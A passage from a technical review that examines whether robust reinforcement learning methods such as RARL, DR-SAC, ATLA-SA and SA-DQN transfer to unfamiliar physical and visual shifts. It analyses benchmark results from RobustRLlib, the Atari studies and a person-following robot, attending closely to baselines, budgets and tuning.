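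PPO's performance fell less when the same noise was present in training. This is the closest Robust-Gymnasium comes to comparing robust with standard training, because the algorithm, robot and noise are the same and the only difference is whether PPO was trained with the noise. The result supports training with noise that engineers expect. The evidence is thin, though, since Gu and colleagues typically used three seeds for single-agent experiments and plot the in-training results as learning curves.

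A trained policy doesn't use the reward to choose its actions, so noise in the reward can affect only training. Gu and colleagues trained PPO with reward noise and tested it without any noise. It scored 6,812 after training with a noise level of 0.10 and 6,351 with 0.15, compared with 5,751 after ordinary training. Wibowo and colleagues note that this experiment compares differently trained policies, whereas the other tests expose one fixed policy to noise.

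With so few seeds, the gains of 18 and 10 percent could be due to chance. Some noise could also help PPO explore, as the pushes in RARL seemed to help TRPO find better gaits. PCRPO, which balances reward against safety limits, likewise got more reward on a simulated walker when trained and tested with disturbances than without them.

### Robust methods without a standard baseline

Gu and colleagues also tested four methods that they class as robust. OMPO is designed for learning while the dynamics change. RSC, which builds on SAC, alters recorded experience to break misleading associations, such as one between an object's color and its position. ATLA trains against an opponent that distorts observations. DBC learns a compact description of the state without irrelevant detail. All four methods were trained with the disruption present.

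OMPO controlled an ant under varying wind and gravity and a hopper with varying torso and foot lengths. Both did much worse than without these changes. But no standard algorithm was run under the same conditions, so we can't tell whether SAC or PPO would have lost more or less. The changes may also have made the tasks harder, apart from the variation itself. The ant's gravity varied between 9.81 and about 19.6 meters per second squared, averaging one and a half times Earth's gravity. If the comparison run used normal gravity, some of the loss came from the extra weight rather than the variation.

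Gu and colleagues compared RSC, ATLA and DBC on two robot arm tasks. The arm had to open a door whose distance and handle height varied together, and lift an object whose position and color varied together. RSC did best and learned most steadily, although Gu and colleagues describe its training efficiency as something to improve. They did not test plain SAC on these tasks, though it would have been the natural control because RSC is built on it.

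These two tasks also seem better suited to testing RSC at deployment than during training. An arm that relies on color to find an object will fail when the color no longer matches the position. If color and position vary together in both training and testing, relying on color does no harm, and the test can't detect the weakness that RSC is meant to correct.

PPO and SAC faced noisy observations and actions on HalfCheetah, while the robust methods faced changed environments on other tasks, so it is impossible to calculate the gain of any of the four robust methods over its base algorithm. The results show that standard PPO can fail badly under unfamiliar noise and that some robust methods also struggle when the environment changes. They provide no evidence on whether robust training transfers better than standard training.

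### Later comparisons

*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) later used M2TD3 as a baseline. Its robust method, AD-RRL, was trained for 1.5 million steps in MuJoCo's default physics and was then tested under changed physical parameters, a different kind of shift. Over five tasks, including Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker, AD-RRL outperformed M2TD3, PPO and TRPO in most cases. It also improved on PolyGRAD, the method it was built on, so its base-relative gain is positive. The win over M2TD3 is harder to interpret because all the agents were trained in the default environment. If that included M2TD3, it was trained without the varied environments it depends on.

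In October 2026, *RobustRLlib* provided the comparison missing from Robust-Gymnasium by running standard and robust methods through the same shifts. Chen and colleagues, whose team included Gu and Shi from Robust-Gymnasium, kept that suite's interface for random disturbances. They also added control delay, which they say neither RRLS nor Robust-Gymnasium evaluates.

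## RobustRLlib: 17 robust methods under the same shifts

*RobustRLlib* tested far more methods than RRLS did. The robust methods scored higher on average than the non-robust ones at every level of shift. About half of that lead disappears when we compare each robust method with its own base algorithm, and some of the rest may come from longer training, memory or tuning.

### The main grid

The main comparison covers 20 algorithms, six standard and fourteen robust. PPO, SAC and six of the robust algorithms are online methods, which learn by acting in a simulator. The other twelve are offline methods, which learn from a fixed set of about a million recorded transitions. The library's three remaining methods appear only in separate simulated tests with a humanoid and a drawer.

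Each of the 220 conditions changes one thing about a task, with 110 conditions for online methods and 110 for offline methods. Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d account for 144 of them. On these robots, Chen and colleagues multiplied gravity, the build of the body or the strength of the motors by 0.9 or 1.1 at the mildest of four levels, and moved the multiplier in steps of 0.1 to 0.6 or 1.4 at the most severe. The other conditions involve a reaching arm, a robot hand that opens a door, two mazes, a racing car and a lunar lander. Of the 220 conditions, 212 alter the physics and eight interfere with the policy's actions in the mazes. No condition distorts the policy's observations.

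To combine tasks with different rewards, they rescaled each average return *R*:

$$S=100\,\frac{R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}$$

For the three walking and hopping robots, a score of 0 equals a random policy's return and 100 equals an expert's. One point equals about 33 units of reward on Hopper and 124 on HalfCheetah. The final average gives each task equal weight, regardless of how many conditions it has.

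The robust group led the standard group by 10.3 points at the mildest level and by 5.1 at the strongest, while both groups' scores fell. The smaller lead could mean that robust training protects less well against large changes, or it could result from all scores falling by the same proportion. For example, if the robust methods scored 80 and the standard ones 70, a stronger shift that halved both scores would cut the lead from 10 points to 5, although both groups would have kept the same share of their performance.

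A method whose lead is largest under the smallest shift may also have led before any shift. RARL, for example, beat its base algorithm on several unchanged tasks in its inventors' tests. Scores under a shift alone can't show whether a policy was better from the start or lost less because of the shift.

On some of the other tasks, the shifts also don't move steadily in one direction from level to level. The reaching arm's motors have 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 times their normal strength at the first three levels and double strength at the fourth. In one maze, the third level raises motor strength by 40 percent and the fourth lowers it by the same amount. The trend across levels is easiest to interpret on the three MuJoCo robots.

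### Pooled gains and base-relative gains

The 10.3 and 5.1 points are leads over a pool of all six standard algorithms, so they include any head start from a strong base algorithm:

$$\underbrace{S_{\text{robust}}-S_{\text{pool}}}_{\text{pooled gain}}=\underbrace{S_{\text{robust}}-S_{\text{base}}}_{\text{base-relative gain}}+\underbrace{S_{\text{base}}-S_{\text{pool}}}_{\text{head start}}$$

Only the base-relative gain can be due to the robustness mechanism. Chen and colleagues report both kinds of gain for five families of methods, averaged over the main grid. The brackets in the table contain 95 percent intervals.

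| Family | Methods with a matched base | Base-relative gain | Pooled gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, altered simulator (RARL, DR-SAC) | 2 of 3 | +6.6 [3.8, 9.6] | +9.6 [7.3, 11.8] |
| Online, altered learning (ATLA, ATLA-SA, RSC) | 3 of 3 | +5.5 [2.8, 8.3] | +9.5 [7.2, 11.8] |
| Offline, altered learning (RFQI, RORL, ATLA) | 1 of 3 | +3.8 [0.8, 6.4] | +2.9 [1.3, 4.4] |
| Offline, generative model (ROMB, FWM, PLR-PVL) | 3 of 3 | +2.5 [−0.3, 4.9] | +9.8 [7.9, 11.7] |
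| Offline, altered data (RSC, RAMBO) | 1 of 2 | −0.1 [−2.7, 2.1] | +7.6 [4.2, 11.1] |

The pooled figure can be misleading, as the generative family shows. Its three methods learn a model of the robot's dynamics from recorded data and use that model's predictions in training. They have the largest lead over the pool, 9.8 points. But all three build on IQL, a standard offline algorithm that avoids evaluating actions missing from the data. They beat IQL by only 2.5 points, and the interval includes zero. IQL must therefore score about 7.3 points above the pool, roughly three-quarters of the family's lead, without any added robustness mechanism.

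The offline version of RSC, which also builds on IQL, did no better than IQL alone (its base-relative gain is −0.1). Yet its family leads the pool by 7.6 points.

Pooling can also hide one method's gain. The offline version of ATLA beat IQL by 3.8 points, while its family led the pool by only 2.9. If both numbers are right, the other two members, RFQI and RORL, must average about a point below the standard pool. RORL was strong enough for Chen and colleagues to use it in their later tests, so the weaker method was probably RFQI, which also did poorly in Cui and colleagues' experiments.

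The average pooled gain for all fourteen robust methods is 7.9 points, with each family weighted by its number of methods. For the ten methods with a matched base, the average base-relative gain is 4.1 points. The five online methods gained an average of 5.9 points, and the five offline methods gained 2.2.

The pool also combines four offline algorithms with two online ones, so an online robust method's advantage over the pool includes any benefit of training in a simulator rather than on recorded data. Even without a robustness mechanism, PPO and SAC, the base algorithms of ATLA, ATLA-SA and RSC, scored about 4 points above the pool.

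Chen and colleagues suggest that offline methods gain less because their data cover few of the tested conditions and because they already use conservative updates. Standard offline algorithms are also conservative, so a robust method has less to add to them. MOPO, for example, lowers the reward of simulated experience when its model is uncertain.

### What the family averages combine

The intervals come from resampling the five training seeds, so they reflect variation between training runs but not variation from the choice of tasks or methods. The offline gains of 3.8 and −0.1 each come from a single method, so they are weak evidence about the rest of that method's family.

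The highest base-relative gain, 6.6, is an average over two different methods. TRPO was not among the standard algorithms in the main grid, so the two matched methods must be RARL built on PPO and domain randomization built on SAC (DR-SAC). RARL trains for the worst-case forces within a limit, while DR-SAC trains for average performance over a range of simulators. The family average doesn't show which method contributed more, so it doesn't settle whether training for the worst case adds anything to training in varied environments, a question RRLS left open.

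Not all of the methods labeled "robust" here train against a worst case. FWM predicts several steps ahead and trains on the predicted rewards, without looking for a bad case. PLR-PVL chooses among three learned models, but it favors the one whose future most exceeds the current value estimate, not the one with the worst outcome. RAMBO normally trains its dynamics model to make the policy fail, but on Walker2d Chen and colleagues set the weight of that adversarial part to zero. A gain by one of these methods supports its particular design, which may have little to do with the worst-case objective.

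### Inside and outside the training range

DR-SAC is the only online method in the grid whose training varied the quantities that most of the tests changed. For Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, its training drew gravity, body build and motor strength independently from 0.9 to 1.1 times their normal values. The mildest test level is at the edge of this range, and the other three are beyond it. Across all the online tasks except the racing car, 18 of DR-SAC's 92 test conditions are at the edge of its training range, 70 are beyond it, and four involve another kind of shift.

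The grid therefore mainly tests how well randomization extrapolates, and doesn't show how well DR-SAC could have done with a range that included the tests. Engineers face the same extrapolation problem when they underestimate how far a real robot will differ from its simulator. On Glossop and colleagues' cart-pole, widening the range to include the test condition removed most of the error. A range of 0.6 to 1.4 would probably have raised DR-SAC's scores at the stronger levels, though it might have lowered them somewhat near the normal settings.

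For the other robust online methods, nearly all the shifts in the grid differ in kind from what they trained on. ATLA and ATLA-SA trained with distorted observations. RSC trained on experience altered to remove misleading associations. RARL trained against an opponent that applied forces of up to 5 newtons to the robot's feet, and to HalfCheetah's torso as well. A force of 5 newtons equals the weight of only about half a kilogram. Raising gravity by 40 percent adds about 25 newtons to the weight of a 6.36-kilogram torso, so RARL's opponent could not have reproduced that change during training.

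The 5.5-point gain for ATLA, ATLA-SA and RSC is thus a positive result for transfer to another kind of shift. It contrasts with the RRLS results, where a policy trained against interference with its motors did worse than TD3 when the body changed. But two of the three methods are versions of ATLA, which differed from PPO in other ways besides having an opponent.

### How ATLA and ATLA-SA work

ATLA stands for alternating training with learned adversaries. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, developed it for robots whose sensors can mislead them. The opponent doesn't touch the robot or its surroundings. It replaces the true state *s* with a false observation *ŝ*, which must stay within a small distance ε of *s*, and the policy has to act on the false one:

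$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\right],\qquad \hat s_t=\nu(s_t),\quad \|\hat s_t-s_t\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,\quad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s_t)$$

The distance is the largest error in any single measurement. On Hopper, Chen and colleagues set ε to 0.075 on normalized observations, so the opponent could change each measurement by up to 0.075 times its typical spread.

For a fixed policy, finding the most harmful false observations is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The opponent's action is the distortion, and its reward is the negative of the robot's. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the opponent with PPO. They alternated between training the policy and training the opponent, as in RARL. The resulting attacks reduced a standard Ant policy's return from 5,687 to −872 by making the robot run the wrong way.

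When the opponent is fixed, the policy faces a harder problem than usual because it no longer sees the true state, but memory can help. Zhang and colleagues show this in a small grid where a robot must reach a target and avoid traps while an opponent can shift the robot's apparent position by one cell. Under attack, the policy that was optimal without an opponent repeatedly walked into a trap. This policy was an exact solution, so a better neural network would not have fixed the problem. A policy that used past observations received close to a perfect reward under the same attack.

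ATLA-SA adds two things to ATLA. One is memory, in the form of a recurrent network trained on histories of up to 100 steps. The other is a penalty for reacting strongly to small changes in the observation:

$$\text{penalty}=\kappa\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\max_{\|\hat s-s\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big)\right]$$

The KL divergence measures how much the policy's choice of action changes when *ŝ* replaces *s*. A short search looks for the false observation that changes this choice most, and κ sets the penalty's weight. The policy then learns to behave similarly in states that look almost the same.

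Zhang and colleagues tested these parts separately. The table shows some of their results on Hopper. The action attack gives the policy the false observation that changes its action most. The last column is the lowest score over six types of attack.

| Training on Hopper | No attack | Random noise | Action attack | Worst of all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 636 |
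| PPO with memory | 3,060 | 2,410 | 2,397 | 784 |
| ATLA without memory | 2,559 | 2,153 | 1,679 | 976 |
| ATLA with memory | 3,487 | 3,474 | 3,081 | 1,224 |
| ATLA-SA | 3,291 | 3,165 | 2,814 | 1,772 |

Under the action attack, memory alone raised PPO's score by 987 points, compared with 269 for the opponent alone. Scores vary a lot between episodes, but memory alone also helped far more than the opponent on Ant under the same attack. Under the worst attack, memory alone helped little on Hopper, and the opponent and the penalty accounted for most of the improvement.

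A policy trained this way can still be weak against an unfamiliar attack. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) introduced a different learned attack and trained a variant of ATLA against it. The original ATLA did slightly better than the variant against the attack it had trained with, but far worse against the new one. Vinitsky and colleagues found a similar weakness in policies trained against a single opponent that disturbed their actions.

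### One source of shift at a time

The main grid includes no observation tests, so Chen and colleagues ran a second set of tests that varied the source of the shift. They ran both online and offline methods in each of 22 Hopper settings, for a total of 44 conditions. Five settings distort observations, five distort actions, five change the dynamics, five introduce delays, and two disturb the reward during training.

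DR-SAC scored highest on the five dynamics tests, which were its target. Three of them reduce motor strength to 0.8 or vary it over time between 0.8 and 1.2, beyond the training range of 0.9 to 1.1. The other two use different kinds of shift, an occasional push of 60 newtons and random noise in the state.

DR-SAC also scored highest on delays, although it was trained without them. The delays were short, at most 16 milliseconds for observations and 8 for actions. A policy that can cope with weaker or stronger motors may have more room for error, which would also help when its commands arrive late. But the underlying algorithm, SAC, may explain part of the lead. Chen and colleagues found that algorithms of SAC's type, which can reuse old experience, generally scored higher than those of PPO's type on the MuJoCo locomotion tasks. The ranking compares scores, not gains over each method's base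 algorithm, so DR-SAC probably started ahead of the methods built on PPO.

ATLA-SA scored highest on distorted observations, the kind of shift it was designed for. Some of these tests may go beyond the range it was designed for. In one, each measurement receives Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 times its typical spread. About 45 percent of these errors are larger than 0.075, the limit for ATLA-SA's opponent. However, random noise is usually less harmful than an attack of the same size, so larger errors don't necessarily make the test harder.

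Two of the five observation tests use the action attack, at strengths of 0.02 and 0.05. The library's version of this attack needs a policy without memory, but ATLA-SA's policy has memory, and it is unclear how the attack handles ATLA-SA's history. If it optimizes only the latest observation, it is weaker against ATLA-SA than against the other methods, and these two tests overstate ATLA-SA's lead.

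ATLA-SA also led on distorted actions, and its memory may have helped here as well. One test adds 0.05 to every motor command throughout the episode, and a policy with memory could use recent observations to detect that the robot keeps drifting the same way. The smoothness penalty could also help, because a small error in an action leads to a slightly unexpected state, and the penalty keeps the next action from changing abruptly.

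Chen and colleagues conclude that a method's stated target doesn't fully predict where it works best. Both online leaders came first on their own targets, but each also led on a second source that its stated target didn't predict. Among offline methods, the leader varied from source to source, and most scores stayed close to those of the base algorithms.

All of these rankings come from Hopper. In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) trained the same algorithms on two popular simulated versions of this robot, with 30 seeds each. On the version from OpenAI's Gym collection, two algorithms that learn a model of the environment did as well as SAC or better. On DeepMind's version, which has an extra joint and a different reward, both got no reward, while SAC made some progress. Since the ranking of standard algorithms can change between two versions of Hopper, the ranking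 of robust ones may well change between Hopper and a humanoid.

### Several shifts at once

Real robots rarely differ from their simulators in only one way. Chen and colleagues therefore built two tests that apply many changes together, one for Hopper and one for Pusher, a simulated arm that pushes an object to a goal. They took the list of changes for Hopper from *OmniH2O* (2024), a system for controlling humanoids, and the list for Pusher from *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017). Both systems had used domain randomization for training.

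They kept the kinds of change but not their sizes.

| Quantity | Original training range | Range in the compound test |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper: link mass | × 0.7–1.3 | × 0.81–1.17 |
| Hopper: motor strength or controller gain | × 0.75–1.25 | × 0.84–1.14 |
| Hopper: action delay | 20–60 ms | 8–16 ms |
| Pusher: link mass | × 0.25–4 | × 0.03–32 |
| Pusher: joint damping | × 0.2–20 | × 0.02–1,800 |
| Pusher: motor strength or controller gain | × 0.5–2 | × 0.18–5.7 |
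| Pusher: sensor noise, share of typical spread | 5% | 12.5% |

The limits on mass, damping and motor strength match the original limits raised to the power of 0.6 for Hopper and 2.5 for Pusher. This makes the Hopper test milder than the original and the Pusher test far more severe. A joint with 1,800 times its normal damping barely moves, so perhaps no policy could push the object. Some Pusher failures may therefore reflect impossible conditions rather than poor robustness.

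For its main comparison under combined changes, RobustRLlib uses ATLA-SA as its strongest online method and RORL as its strongest offline one. RORL trains ten value estimates and penalizes actions for which they differ. It also smooths the policy and its values around recorded states. With all the changes applied together, both methods fell below half of their nominal score, a larger drop than any single change caused.

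On Hopper, however, a single shift could lower the score that much. Delay alone lowered it by about two-thirds, and changes in the dynamics lowered it even more. The compound result therefore doesn't show that Hopper's policies fail because shifts interact. On Pusher, changes in the dynamics again did the most damage, and moving the goal by 25 centimeters lowered the score by about a quarter.

The comparison between sources also depends on how many changes each one includes. In the Hopper test, "dynamics" combines changes in friction, mass and motor strength with a 119-newton push, while "latency" is a single delay. Splitting dynamics into four separate sources might have put latency first.

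ATLA-SA was also an odd choice for this test, because DR-SAC had performed best in the single-source tests of dynamics and delay, the two changes that did the most damage to Hopper. Neither ATLA-SA nor RORL trained with varied physics or delays, so most of the changes differed in kind from those they had trained on. Their collapse is therefore not evidence about domain randomization over a suitable range. Measuring any gain over the base algorithm would also require knowing PPO's loss under the same changes.

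*OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, November 2026), a benchmark that trains simulated robot hands to play the piano, gives some independent support for the finding that disturbances add up. With three hands playing *Für Elise*, PPO's score fell as the researchers added disturbances to the observations, rewards, actions, gravity and starting position of the hands. In separate tests of PPO with one disturbance at a time, distorted actions and starting positions reduced performance most, while changes in gravity and friction generally had less effect. The shift that matters most depends on the task, as Chen and colleagues also found when they compared Hopper with Pusher.

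The piano tests also support the warning about base algorithms. Under random action or reward noise, plain SAC did about as well as A2P-SAC, a version designed to withstand disturbed actions. Both outperformed PPO, as well as SCPO and EPPO, two other methods in the benchmark's robust comparison.

### Budget, memory and tuning

A method's gain over its base measures the effect of its robustness mechanism only if the two differ in nothing else. In the main grid, ATLA-SA differs from PPO in its opponent, penalty, memory and longer training. The grid doesn't include PPO with memory and five million training steps as a control. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, PPO with memory clearly outperformed plain PPO under several attacks. Memory could also explain part of ATLA-SA's gain in the main grid, since it can help a policy recognize a heavier body or weaker motors.

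Chen and colleagues defend ATLA's longer training by noting that its inventors compared it with PPO at the same unequal budgets. Zhang and colleagues report that training PPO for longer may slightly improve its score without an attack but doesn't help under strong attacks. That answers the objection to unequal budgets for attacks on observations. But the main grid has no such attacks, and a slightly better policy might also score better with, say, 10 percent more gravity.

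The five million steps also cover only the policy's training. ATLA's opponent needs its own training steps, and *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) notes that this kind of alternating training uses twice as many steps. An equal-budget test would be feasible, since *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* trained ATLA for two million steps on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah.

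The difference in steps between PPO and SAC is easier to justify because PPO runs faster. On Walker2d, PPO took 0.8 hours to run two million steps, while SAC took 1.6 hours to run one million. The difference in steps also doesn't affect a robust method's gain over its base algorithm, as long as both have the same budget.

RSC-SAC and DR-SAC have the same budgets as SAC, which makes them better tests of a robustness mechanism than ATLA. On the reaching task, however, DR-SAC used a learning rate of 0.001 and a discount factor of 0.95, while SAC used 0.0003 and 0.99. The lower discount factor shortens the planning horizon, which could help on a task that lasts only 50 steps, so some of DR-SAC's gain there may not come from randomization.

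Tuning favored the robust methods more generally. PPO used the same learning rate, discount factor and other listed training settings on every online task. RARL had its own force limit, update schedule and warm-up period for several tasks, and ATLA had separate learning rates for each of the three MuJoCo robots. Some task-specific tuning is unavoidable, because a force chosen to challenge a hopping robot doesn't suit a racing car. But it gives the robust methods more chances to suit each task, and gains of about 4 points are small enough for this to matter.

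These objections apply most to the 5.5 points for ATLA, ATLA-SA and RSC. They apply less to the 6.6 points for RARL and DR-SAC, which had the same budgets as their base algorithms and no added memory. The 6.6 points are therefore better evidence that robust training in an altered simulator helps outside the training conditions, though they come from two methods.

All of these tests took place in simulators, and each changed a known quantity by a known amount. A simulated Hopper with weaker motors still follows the same floor-contact equations as the Hopper in training. A physical robot's contact with the floor would also differ from those equations, and none of the 220 conditions includes that difference.

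## Policies hardened against pixel attacks, tested on ordinary visual change

Most of the shifts so far changed a robot's body, its surroundings or its motors. A robot that steers by camera must also cope with changes in what it sees, such as dimmer light, a dirty lens or a camera mount that has slipped a degree. One family of robust methods hardens policies against tiny image changes that an attacker computes pixel by pixel. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested whether this hardening also helps against ordinary visual change and concluded that it can make policies more fragile.

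### The ball and the penalty

Much of this work uses Atari video games and DQN, a standard algorithm that estimates the return of each possible action from the screen image and takes the action with the highest estimate. An attacker who slightly alters the image may be able to change which action DQN takes.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, limited the attacker with the same kind of bound that ATLA later used. The altered picture must stay in *B*(*s*), the ball of radius ε around the true picture *s*. On the Atari games they set ε to 1/255, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. Each pixel can therefore change by one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale, which nobody would notice. But an 84-by-84 frame has 7,056 pixels, and the attacker can push every one of them in the most harmful direction.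 The simplest attack finds these directions from the gradient of a loss *L* and takes a single step:

$$\hat s=s+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_s L\big)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps instead and moves the picture back into the ball whenever it leaves.

SA-DQN, the method that Zhang and colleagues developed, adds a penalty to DQN's usual training loss. If *a*\* is the best action for the true picture, the penalty is

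$$\sum_s\max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \max_{a\neq a^*}\big[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\big],\,-c\Big\}$$

Suppose a Pong agent values moving up at 10 and moving down at 9, but the worst image within the allowed pixel changes shifts these values to 9.4 and 9.6. The agent would now move down, and the penalty is the difference, 0.2. Training reduces the penalty until moving up leads by at least *c* on every image the search finds, and a larger lead doesn't reduce it further.

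PGD can miss the worst picture in the ball, so Zhang and colleagues also used a convex relaxation, which calculates an upper bound on the penalty over the whole ball. This version can certify that no picture in the ball changes the action.

They justify the penalty with a theorem. The most value a policy can lose to the attacker is at most a constant α times the largest change in its action probabilities within the ball, where

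$$\alpha=2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]\max|r|$$

With γ = 0.99 and rewards no larger than 1, α is about 19,800, while the highest possible return is 100. DQN's action probabilities either stay the same or change completely, so the bound gives no useful lower limit on return if an attacker can change the action even once. The bound is still a reason to keep actions stable.

### Scores inside the ball

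The table compares plain DQN with the convex version of SA-DQN, both with and without a ten-step PGD attack.

| Game | DQN, no attack | DQN, attack | SA-DQN, no attack | SA-DQN, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | −21 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | 34 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| BankHeist | 1,308 | 56 | 1,235 | 1,232 |

SA-DQN scored almost as well under attack as without it, though its normal score was slightly lower than DQN's on two of the games. Mixing attacked pictures into DQN's training did not work, and those policies scored −21, 0 and 9 under attack. Certificates covered every action SA-DQN took in Pong and 98 percent in BankHeist, but only 48 percent in a fourth game, RoadRunner.

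Later methods changed the training loss but kept the perturbation ball. RADIAL, from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020), penalizes actions whose possible values overlap with those of the chosen action. WocaR, from *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022), estimates the worst-case return directly. CAR-DQN, from *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024), reduces the largest error in the value estimates instead of the average error. It more than doubled SA-DQN's score on RoadRunner when both used PGD in training.

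Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* that a policy can have this protection without losing any normal performance. A perturbation inside the ball rarely changes which action is truly best, so the best ordinary policy is also the most robust one, except in a few states. Their proof concerns exact solutions, and SA-DQN's lower score on Freeway shows that trained networks can still lose some normal performance.

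### Small to the eye, large in pixels

The ε-ball limits how much each pixel can change, but people don't compare pictures pixel by pixel. If the whole Pong screen moves one pixel to the right, a viewer sees the same game, but pixels at the edges of the white ball switch between black and white. Each of those pixels changes by up to 255 steps, so the shifted picture can be 255 times as far from the original as ε allows.

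Rotation has a similar effect. Rotating an 84-by-84 frame by 1.4 degrees moves the middle of each edge by about one pixel and the corners by about one and a half. Blur and perspective changes also alter pixel values sharply wherever a bright object meets a dark background.

A small uniform change in brightness can fall within the perturbation limit ε. At ε = 1/255, raising every pixel by one intensity level is allowed, but raising every pixel by ten exceeds the limit. Rotation and perspective changes are a different kind of shift, since the camera angle never varied in training. None of these changes removes information that the player needs. The best move in Pong is the same when the picture is tilted by three degrees, so a policy that fails there has learned to depend on the exact position of objects on the screen.

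### The Atari tests

Korkmaz first tested standard policies, trained with an improved version of DQN, on five games: BankHeist, JamesBond, Pong, Riverraid and TimePilot. The tests changed brightness and contrast, blurred the picture, rotated it, shifted it by one or two pixels, altered its perspective or added compression artifacts. Each result is an average over ten runs.

On BankHeist, the standard policy scored 2 points after a rotation of 1.4 degrees, 13 after a shift of one pixel in each direction, and 18 with blur. It scored 15 under an attack computed specifically against it. On Pong, a three-degree rotation lowered the score to −20.6, close to the minimum of −21. In most cases, a measure of visual similarity designed to match human judgment rated the ordinary changes as smaller than the computed attack. Standard training is therefore a weak baseline for judging hardened policies on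 these changes.

Korkmaz then compared standard policies with SA-DDQN (a version of SA-DQN) and RADIAL on BankHeist and Pong. The table shows each policy's drop in score as a percentage of the gap between its normal score and the lowest possible score.

| Change | BankHeist: SA-DDQN | BankHeist: RADIAL | BankHeist: standard | Pong: SA-DDQN | Pong: RADIAL | Pong: standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
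| Brightness and contrast | 88.1 | 95.9 | 97.1 | 100 | 100 | 99.6 |
| Compression | 96.0 | 100 | 98.4 | 100 | 100 | 96.2 |
| Perspective | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.2 | 100 | 99.6 |
| Blur | 0.3 | 98.5 | 98.3 | 80.5 | 90.1 | 100 |
| Rotation | 100 | 99.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.0 |
| Shift | 100 | 100 | 98.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

These results don't show that standard training is more robust. Nearly every policy collapsed, and the one large difference favors hardening. On BankHeist, SA-DDQN lost almost nothing to blur, while the standard policy lost 98 percent. Korkmaz reused the settings from the first experiment, which were strong enough to break standard policies, so this comparison could hardly have shown an advantage for standard training.

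Korkmaz's conclusion is based on another set of tests, which varied the strength of the brightness, contrast, rotation and compression changes. Over a wide range of strengths, the hardened policies lost more performance than the standard ones. When Korkmaz raised brightness by 3.1 to 20, the hardened policy collapsed, while the standard policy's loss was negligible. If these numbers are on the 256-step scale, as seems likely from the other settings, the change is between 1 and 8 percent of the full range.

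This result is more worrying than the failures under rotation, because the hardened policy had been trained on small changes of the same sort. Korkmaz suggests that hardening concentrates on fine, pixel-level patterns and leaves policies more vulnerable to broad changes. An analysis of the images supports part of this explanation, since computed attacks mostly add fine detail while brightness changes affect the whole image. But the pixel changes allowed in training also include small uniform brightness changes, and the analysis did not examine what the networks learned from the images.

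Korkmaz doesn't state the perturbation limit ε used to train the hardened policies, so it is unclear how far the brightness changes in the tests exceeded it. The tests also don't include a policy trained on varied brightness and camera angles, the image version of domain randomization.

### A robot that follows people

*Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) tested hardened networks on a physical robot with four wheels, a camera and a laser scanner. The robot follows a person at a distance of about one meter. One network recognizes hand gestures that tell the robot to start or stop following, and the other turns each laser scan into one of seven movement commands.

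Both networks were trained with supervised learning, not reinforcement learning. They learned from recorded examples labeled with the correct answer (1,825 images for the gestures and 2,705 scans for the movements). The experiments are therefore evidence about hardened perception and control, but not directly about robust RL.

Lechner and colleagues hardened the gesture network against pixel changes of up to one or two brightness steps (ε = 1 or 2). They then tested the robot in seven scenarios, including direct sunlight, artificial lighting and an operator in a surgical mask. The standard network wrongly switched the robot's mode twice, as did the network with ε = 1. The network with ε = 2 did so 18 times.

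Only 8 of those 18 errors came from the scenarios with a mask, sunlight or artificial light. The other 10 came from simpler scenarios, such as driving forward and backward, so the hardened network had become worse at recognizing gestures in general. Its accuracy on ordinary validation images had already dropped from 98 to 72 percent. On attacked training images, its accuracy was only 32.5 percent, about the same as guessing among three gestures. The hardening barely worked even against pixel changes of the size it was trained to resist, so this network is a poor test of whether such protection transfers.

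For the movement network, a safety rule against driving forward when the scanner detects something within 20 centimeters in front replaced the ball. Training enforced the rule at three levels of strictness. Level 1 applied it only when at least three neighboring laser rays detected the object, level 2 applied it when at least one did, and level 3 applied it to a still wider set of scans.

| Movement network | Validation accuracy | Scenarios completed |
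|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Level 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Level 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Level 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The standard network completed every scenario, although an attacker could make it drive toward a large object 10 centimeters away. The hardened networks were provably immune to this attack but got stuck or went wrong in places such as a narrow hallway. The level 3 network reached only 57 percent accuracy on its training data, so it had failed to learn the task.

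Lechner and colleagues distinguish three types of error. A transient error affects an isolated input, while the network handles neighboring inputs correctly. A systematic error affects every input. A conditional error affects only one region of inputs. They prove that, under certain assumptions, training with safety rules gives an expected error at least as high outside the protected regions as inside them. The robot's behavior fitted this analysis. The gesture errors were scattered across scenarios, so they interpret them as transient. The movement networks at levels 1 and 2 failed only when driving forward, close to the boundary of the rule.

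### The re-examination

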